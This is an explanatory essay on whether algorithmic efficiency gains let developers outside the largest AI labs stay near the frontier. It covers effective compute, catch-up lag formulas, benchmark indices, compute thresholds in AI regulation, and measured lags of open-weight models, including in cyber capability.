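# Whether algorithmic progress lets developers outside the largest AI labs reach near-frontier models

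## What catching up means, and who would be doing it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, improve partly because developers use more computation to train them and partly because they learn to get more out of the same computation. Some forecasters conclude from these efficiency gains that a developer with a small budget can stay close to the best models. Others reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the same improvements on far more hardware.

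Publications from 2026 support both sides of this debate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has a chapter headed "Open models caught up on capability and price". Two months after the survey's September edition, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave reasons why Chinese models might slip to nine months behind their American rivals. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from using "catching up" for two different achievements.

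### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text. For example, Microsoft (2026) reports pre-training MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens.

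A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both, using examples of good answers, human or automatic ratings, and practice with tools such as a code editor. According to The Decoder, the American start-up Arcee AI had too little computing time to run post-training for as long as planned, and it calls the resulting model preliminary.

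Reasoning training is a newer part of post-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, writing out long intermediate working, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers (reinforcement learning). This stage alone can be a large undertaking. Reflection AI, another American start-up, says it ran this stage for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia chips and generated over 100 million attempts (Under30CEO, *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam*, 2026).

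Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute at six operations per parameter per token. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are used for any given token, and 17 trillion tokens of training text. Six times 13 billion times 17 trillion is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure covers only pre-training. It also excludes experiment compute, which is used for trial runs to find out what works and accounts for most of the compute spending at AI companies.

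With more training compute, a developer can train a larger model, use more text, or both. A larger model can learn finer patterns in language and facts, and more text contains more of those patterns. Researchers who trained models of different sizes found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, a relationship called a scaling law. The curve flattens because each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so each further reduction by that fraction takes about ten times as much compute as the last.

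### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods or better data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Examples include the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the filtering of low-quality text from training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data rather than algorithms.

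Suppose a follower has 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and a leader has 10²⁵, and someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for any given capability to a quarter. The follower can now match its old model with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or use all its compute to train a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the old method. That larger figure is the follower's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. But the leader can use the method too, which raises its effective compute to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still ten times the follower's.

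An efficiency gain therefore narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to each method that followers might use. The example also assumes that the method improves efficiency by the same factor at every budget. Some methods help more on larger training runs (scale-dependent improvements), and these widen the leader's advantage.

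### Matching the past and keeping up with the present

Catching up can mean matching a level of ability that a leader reached at some past date, or it can mean staying close to the best model as better ones keep replacing it. A follower could match every past level and still never stay close to the best model.

Suppose the method in the example is one of a series that together cut the compute needed for a fixed capability fourfold every year. Matching the leader's 10²⁵ FLOP model then takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and about 6 × 10²³ after two. The follower, still limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, can match it after about twenty months. By then it has caught up completely only if the leader has stopped work. If the leader has used those months to develop better methods and run larger training runs, the follower has matched a model the leader surpassed long ago. Both senses of catching up appear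 in a Mozilla report, which describes open models as catching up and also puts them about four months behind.

Which question matters depends on the worry. Epoch AI raises the possibility that, soon after the best models become good enough to help novices develop biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models themselves. That danger arises once models reach a fixed level of capability, so it remains even if the leader is two years ahead, though the lead might help with defences. The second question matters for commercial rivalry and the argument over slowing AI development, because both depend on the size of the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and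 found nobody with a clear answer.

Researchers who measure algorithmic progress distinguish catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. To measure catch-up progress, they note when a capability first appeared and how much compute it took, then look for later models that reached it with less. They can do this with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is the rate at which better methods raise the best available capability for a given growth in compute. It is much harder to measure because researchers need to know how the old methods would perform at today's scale, and nobody has done that training run. Instead, they usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

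The two rates are likely to differ. A follower can train on the outputs of a model that has already reached the goal, which is called distillation, and it knows from the start that the goal is reachable. Both advantages speed up catch-up progress without moving the frontier. However, extra compute may improve models less and less at the frontier, which would make better methods especially valuable there. A fast catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence about whether followers are gaining on the leaders.

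### Putting ability on one scale

Any claim about which developers are behind needs a measure of their models' ability. These measures are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and at either extreme it can't separate stronger models from weaker ones. Two organisations publish indices that combine benchmarks, and most of this debate relies on them.

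The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works somewhat like an IQ test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, and all did worse on the new one, the fitting procedure infers that the new one is harder. Models that never sat the same test can then share a scale. One number can do this job because, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains, scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated.

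The index draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and a model needs results on at least four of them to be scored. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another, and they can shift slightly when new results are added. Epoch AI also warns of some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the index understates their distance from the frontier.

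The Artificial Analysis Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of nine tests, compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The company keeps replacing the tests. When it announced version 4.3 in September 2026, it said it wanted to get closer to real work, keep more of the test material private so that developers could not game it, and stop scores from bunching at the top. These are sensible reasons, but scores from different versions can't be compared. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the index had been rebuilt in between.

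*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a separate Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which had 337. Kimi's lag was 93 days, the time since an earlier Claude model had reached its level. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because time passed. A model's lag at release can therefore differ from its lag today, and neither figure accounts for models that a leader has built but not released.

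Comparisons on a common scale can still mislead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, and that anyone who judges several years of models by one fixed set of benchmarks will misread the gap. An average can also hide large differences in a model's performance across areas. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, at 26.0 on the main Artificial Analysis Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

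### Who the followers are

"Outside the largest labs" takes in developers with almost nothing in common except that their models come after someone else's.

| Type of follower | Developers | A current example |
|---|---|---|
| Rich followers | Alibaba, Meta, xAI | Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Compute-poor labs | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Start-ups | Arcee, Reflection | Arcee's Trinity Large |
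| Non-profits | Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) | Ai2's Olmo 3 |
| Individuals | Anyone with a suitable graphics card | A private adaptation of Trinity Nano, Arcee's 6-billion-parameter model |

Rich followers have data centres, or the money to build them, but still trail, so hardware alone is evidently not enough to put a developer in front. For example, Epoch AI suspects that xAI got less out of the training compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4 than it should have.

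Epoch uses "compute-poor" for labs with around a tenth of the compute of frontier labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Compute-poor labs are not necessarily short of money. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* cites Bloomberg reports from October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to raising at least $12 billion and that investors had valued Moonshot at $50 billion. American export controls limit how many advanced chips that money can buy.

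The start-ups differ even more among themselves. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee built its 400-billion-parameter model for about $20 million. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes a 33-day pre-training run on which the company staked much of its remaining cash. Reflection pays roughly $150 million a month for rented compute, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Each month's bill is about seven times what Arcee's model cost. Yet Reflection's first model, Beam, ranked only tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Index.

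Ai2 works at a smaller scale and publishes its methods. According to Epoch AI, its Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, with some help from distillation. Individuals rarely pre-train models. They usually download one and adjust its weights with additional data (fine-tuning), so what they can do depends on what others release.

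Much of the evidence about followers concerns open-weight or Chinese developers, and neither group is the same as developers with little compute. The groups overlap, since many Chinese labs publish their weights and most have less compute than the American leaders. But the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Alibaba is Chinese but has lately leaned towards keeping its models closed. Meta championed open weights in 2024 and then backed away. If a company of that size publishes a strong model, the open-weight lag shrinks even though no lab with little compute has become better at training. Publishing weights also doesn't reveal the full training method. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe.

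## The theoretical argument: how efficiency gains spread capability

Cheaper training benefits Arcee and Moonshot, but also OpenAI and Google. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. Each year, the access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given budget buys. The paper adapts both ideas from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on AI systems that learn from less data.

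### Access and performance

Their model has two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on training and gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ describes how much computation a dollar buys. Training then turns those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ describes how good the algorithms are. Performance is therefore *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As chips and algorithms improve over time, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and gets better results from a given budget (the performance effect).

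The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates both the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute as algorithms improve.

To show who benefits and when, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little. They suppose that a model gains some ability, "Capability X", once it passes a certain level of performance, which nobody can afford to reach at first. As efficiency improves, performance rises for all three. The large investor reaches that level first because it started closest, followed by the company and then the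 individual or academic group. By the time the last of them gets there, the large investor has moved well past it.

AI capabilities can spread to more people while the same few companies stay ahead. This requires only that more spending buys better performance and that improvements reach everyone. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* applies this argument to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. The efficiency gains that made this possible would probably also let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems.

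Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions and later drop them. Two of the three understate the leaders' advantage. One is that each developer's spending stays constant, but AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with the growth concentrated among the largest investors. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The other is that all developers have equal access to each improvement, but leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, and some design their own chips.

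Their remaining assumption, that developers can use only the models they train themselves, works in the opposite direction. A small company can pay to use a leader's model, download one whose weights the leader has published, or steal one. Any of these can give it a capability long before it could afford to train such a model itself. But a company that gets a model this way has not learned to make one, and it still depends on the leader for the next one.

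Whether followers catch up also depends on how useful extra performance is. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost no room to improve. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and followers catch up. Some uses have no such ceiling. In financial trading or a lawsuit, the reward goes to whoever is better, and a tiny lead may be enough to win it.

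### How long a follower takes

The model predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not when they reach it. Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the timing. Let *a* now stand for yearly algorithmic progress, so that *a* = 3 means a given capability takes a third as much training compute after a year. Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's training compute grows each year, and let *R* be the initial ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's.

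Suppose the leader has just trained a model with *C* operations and the follower can afford *C*/*R*. After *t* years the same capability takes only *C*/*a*ᵗ. The follower can reach it when *a*ᵗ has grown to equal *R*, which happens after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *a* years.

With a tenfold disadvantage and threefold yearly progress, the wait is about 25 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later if progress were about threefold a year. Estimates of *a* vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The wait is 12 months at tenfold yearly progress and about 7 months at sixtyfold.

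This formula leaves out the leader's growth rate because that rate matters only for a follower that wants to keep up with the newest model.

For that comparison, the relevant quantity is effective compute, which for the leader grows by *g* × *a* each year. If *g* is 5 and *a* is 3, it grows fifteenfold. Now let the follower's compute also grow fivefold a year, so that it always has a tenth of the leader's. Its lag is the time the leader's effective compute takes to grow tenfold:

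lag = ln *R* / ln(*ga*) years,

or about 10 months. This lag is constant. A developer with a tenth of the compute can remain ten months behind for as long as both keep growing, so a short and stable lag is no sign that the follower is gaining. To draw level within five years, it would have to expand its compute nearly eightfold every year while the leader expanded fivefold.

If the follower's compute stays flat, the leader pulls away. The lag starts at the same 10 months and then increases by

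ln *g* / ln(*ga*) years per year,

which is about 7 months a year with these numbers. After five years the follower is almost four years behind, and the leader has about 31,000 times its compute. Yet the follower's own models have improved throughout, because better algorithms have tripled its effective compute every year. It is moving along the leader's old path at about two-fifths of the leader's speed.

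The table gives the results for a leader that starts with ten times the follower's compute and expands its own fivefold a year.

| Yearly algorithmic progress (*a*) | Months to match a fixed past model with flat compute | Constant lag if both expand | Added lag per year if the follower stays flat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 25 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 60 | 7 | 5 months | 3 months |

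Faster algorithmic progress shortens every lag in the table because the whole field moves further in a month. But when both developers expand, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute in every row. A fall in the lag from ten months to five therefore does not mean that the difference in ability has halved.

A follower with a flat dollar budget does somewhat better than one with a flat amount of compute, because chips also improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models this case, assuming that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.36, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8, and the leader triples its spending. The follower then retraces the leader's progress at about 55% of the leader's speed, so its lag grows by a little over five months a year.

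All these formulas assume that developers get new methods at the same time and that each method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If followers learned of every method six months late, the constant lag in the first row would rise from about 10 months to between 12 and 13. Scale-dependent improvements would have the same effect as a higher *g*. The formulas also hold *a* and *g* constant for years, which makes them more useful for comparing cases than for predicting a date.

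### When a growing advantage buys less

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that "meek" models, those from developers with small, fixed budgets, will converge in ability with the leaders' models even as the gap in spending grows rapidly. A leader with a thousand times the compute might then have a model that is hardly better.

Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss, the average error a language model makes when predicting text. For a training run with *C* operations, they use

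loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error shrinks by about 30% each time compute grows tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues start a leader and a meek developer with the same $1,000 budget, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, so the meek developer's effective compute nearly quadruples annually. Only the leader also increases its spending, by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows fourteenfold annually. Their formula gives the following gaps, with the last column showing the number of tenfold steps in effective compute between the two.

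| Years since the start | Leader's budget (follower's: $1,000) | Gap in loss | Tenfold steps in effective compute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 11 |

Whether the two developers converge depends on the measure, even with the same training runs. The leader's advantage in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero, because the leader has less and less error left to remove. Its advantage in the logarithm of compute grows by more than half a step every year indefinitely, so the gap also keeps widening on any measure that rises with log compute.

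The last row is not a realistic forecast, because its leader spends about as much on one training run as the whole world produces in a year. Spending would have to slow long before then, but Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown makes little difference to the gap in loss. The timing of the peak is less certain, since they put it at about ten years instead of three when they use an older scaling law in which loss falls more slowly.

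Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers who wrote the earlier paper, examine which measures behave like loss. They call a measure meek if the gap between a leader and a follower whose budget stays flat eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. For example, if two developers approach 100% at different speeds, both end up near 100%.

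Leaving aside some oddly shaped curves, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *ga* each year for the leader and *a* for the follower, taking the logarithm gives two straight lines with slopes ln(*ga*) and ln *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of those slopes into a fixed difference, so the gap neither grows nor vanishes. A measure that grows as log log *C* gains the same amount each time compute is squared, so going from 10¹² to 10²⁴ operations would help as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸. Few people who pay for AI would say its benefits diminish that fast. Any test scored out of 100 meets the condition automatically, however, because its scores have an upper limit.

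Benchmark scores can converge even when the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a benchmark's error rate, once small, falls in proportion to the avoidable loss. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would then make about 30% fewer errors, at any level of ability. When the follower gets 10% of the questions wrong, the leader gets 7% wrong and is three points ahead. When the follower gets 1% wrong, the leader gets 0.7% wrong and is only 0.3 points ahead. That gap hardly matters for homework help, but in a system that handles a million payments, the follower's model would make 10,000 mistakes and the leader's 7,000.

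Fogelson and colleagues show the same split with data from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. They assume that a leader and a follower with a flat budget both start at GPT-4, and they extend an exponential trend from there. After four years, by their formulas, the leader has an 89% chance of completing an hour-long task and the follower has a 56% chance. After twelve years both exceed 99%, but the gap between the longest tasks they can complete half the time has meanwhile grown from about ten hours to more than 150,000. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised estimates, which seems right because the projection extends to tasks longer than a human career.

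Both measures are valid, but for different uses. Chess programs keep improving with more compute, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need the strongest program. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours may stop noticing differences between models, while one who wants to delegate increasingly long projects keeps benefiting from the best model. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to end up concentrated in some fields and widely available in others.

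They also stress that a gap which eventually closes has to widen first, and may stay wide for years. Gundlach and colleagues see another weakness in the original argument, which assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. A leader that trains with reinforcement learning or AI-generated text may use its compute to learn different things, and the two papers' curves need not apply. Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in ability, since a model may need to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict only a few more words correctly.

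The data from Gundlach and colleagues do little to settle the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens have moved close to the best models at any price. This benefits users, but leading companies also sell cheap models, so it need not mean that small developers have caught up. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing, but they called the result inconclusive.

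### Why fixed capabilities matter for regulation

Fogelson and colleagues note that once a model can reliably help novices make biological weapons, further improvement may add little to the harm. For such a fixed capability, the relevant delay is ln *R* / ln *a* years, after which a follower can train an equally dangerous model with 1/*R* of the compute.

This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. At threefold yearly progress, a developer could reproduce it with 10²⁵ operations after 25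 months, without exceeding either threshold. At sixtyfold, this would take 7 months.

To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by *a* every year. Both laws allow for changes. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements as a possible reason. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the legal definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly review is tolerable if *a* is 3, but if *a* is 60, a threshold set correctly at one review would be 60 times too high by the next.

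There is also pressure to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶, which could overwhelm regulators and burden developers whose models are nowhere near the best. A government should raise its threshold as leading developers use more compute if it wants to supervise only the frontier, but lower it if it wants to keep a particular capability under supervision. A law that only requires officials to keep up with technology doesn't specify which of these goals to pursue.

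Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter system, in which governments ban training above a threshold and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress undermines this system because developers become able to train dangerous models within the permitted compute, so governments have to lower the threshold, and eventually developers can train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one chip of the same kind after a little over eight years of threefold yearly progress, or a little over two years of sixtyfold yearly progress. Progress might well stall before then, because nobody knows how little compute a given capability requires. Barnett nevertheless rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and argues that a lasting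 ban would have to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

Others draw more modest conclusions. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would keep thresholds but let regulators revise them quickly, using tests of what models can do to set them. Such tests would show when a model with less compute had gained a known dangerous capability, but they would help less with dangers nobody had thought to test for.

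Pilz and colleagues hope governments can prepare during the delay between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. Large investors will probably encounter the capability first, so governments could require them to test for it and share what they find, then build defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The formula gives a delay of 7 to 25 months for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. There is no delay if the leader publishes the model's weights.

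## How far behind followers are on benchmarks

By the formula in the previous section, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about ten months if, each year, algorithms improve threefold and both developers expand their compute fivefold. Most measured lags are shorter. Since late 2024, researchers have placed the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed models, whose weights are not released. Estimates vary even for a single model. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind by one measure and about eight by another.

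### Computing a lag

A follower's lag is the time between its release and that of the first leading model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, so GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months.

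By June, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was nine points behind because the leaders had improved by that much in the months it took to match GPT-5.4.

A lag measures the age of the leading model that a follower has just matched, not how long today's leader will stay ahead. Researchers who average only completed catch-ups leave out those still in progress. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* describes one such case from 2025. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models, no open-weight model had matched them on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

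Scores are also uncertain, so researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 148 to 159. The leaders had passed 151.6 by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But given the uncertainty, it could have equalled Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6 in February 2026, and in that case the lag was two months.

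Epoch AI accounts for noise in model scores by resampling. It repeatedly draws benchmark results at random from its full collection and recalculates every model's score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This low threshold favors the follower, so noisy scores tend to shorten the estimated lag.

### The general lag

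Epoch AI has published two estimates of the average lag and score gap in general ability. The first, from October 2025, covers the period since January 2023. The lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3) and the gap was 7 ECI points (0 to 14). The second covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, when the lag was 4 months and the gap was 8 points (interval: 7 to 11).

The rise from 3.5 months to four is too small to show that followers are falling further behind. Four months is well inside the first study's interval, and the two studies averaged the lag differently. The first measured it at each level of ability, while the second took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the last date when the frontier was not significantly better than that model. Epoch AI also noted in October 2025 that it had too few test results to score some recent open-weight models, so the gap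 probably looked larger then than it was.

The definition of a match makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's estimated lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the older leader's. The score gap gives a similar figure. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a better guess at how long ago the leaders were about as capable as the best open-weight models. The four-month figure allows for a good deal of bad luck in the followers' scores.

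Two models 8 ECI points apart can look close on one benchmark and far apart on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 0.21 for the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Under the ECI formula, if the follower scores 50% on both, the leader should score about 84% on ARC-AGI but only about 65% on WeirdML.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at Ai2, estimates a similar lag from experience. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) says the gap is holding steady at about six months and expects it to be six to nine months in the future. He had expected it to grow because the leading American companies can spend much more on research, data and computing.

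### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models has halved with each era of language model development. They divide this history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model in each. For the agentic era, they use four benchmarks covering software engineering, online research and office work. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

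That conclusion depends heavily on which model the catch-up time is measured from. The paper starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts regarded it as the first reliable agent, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the paper's own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and measuring from GPT-5.2 means the catch-up time fell by about 30% from one era to the next, not by half. Three eras, each with a few hand-picked models, are also a small sample for establishing a trend.

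A follower that matches the first model of an era has also only reached a fixed past level, while the leaders keep releasing better models. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leaders released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era, and that OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days in the agentic era. The lag of 8.5 months in the reasoning era therefore equaled about two releases, and the lag of 4.8 months in the agentic era equals almost three. A shorter lag in months can still leave followers several models behind, though this doesn't prove that they have fallen further behind in capability, because new releases may be smaller steps than they used to be.

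yaroslavvb's data also show an improvement. Among 324 open-weight models, 23 set a new open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis Index when they came out. The lag of these record-setters peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since come down to between two and 3.5 months. Any trend that starts from the worst lag on record will look favourable, though. The index also uses today's hard tests to rank models from 2023, whose scores sit near the bottom of the scale and are mostly noise.

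The lag has probably fallen since the end of 2024 on the Artificial Analysis Index, but Epoch AI's averages barely moved. These results don't settle whether the lag is shrinking overall, and none of them supports the claim that open models are steadily catching up.

Newer measurements are scarce. Epoch AI had not updated its general estimate of a four-month lag by late November 2026, so that estimate predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The most recent general estimate, from Raschka on 3 December, is a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

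Epoch AI's next estimate of the lag will not be directly comparable with the last. Its *Publications* page says it changed how it calculates the ECI on 4 November 2026. It now fits a Bayesian model instead of resampling the data, which gives ranges of plausible values for every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. It also requires each AI model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative. The lag under the 5% rule depends on how wide the uncertainty is, so the change in method could lengthen or shorten it even if no new AI model is released.

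### Hacking and furniture

Followers can be further behind in one subject than they are on average. Cyber capability has received the most attention because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable of cyberattacks as today's best.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on two leading open-weight models in mid-2026. The main test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, and each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

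AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks. One was a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber work. The longer lag might mean that open-weight models are weaker at sustained work than at short tasks. AISI trusts these results less because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

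Based on the two kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It cautions that the newer figure cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest leading models.

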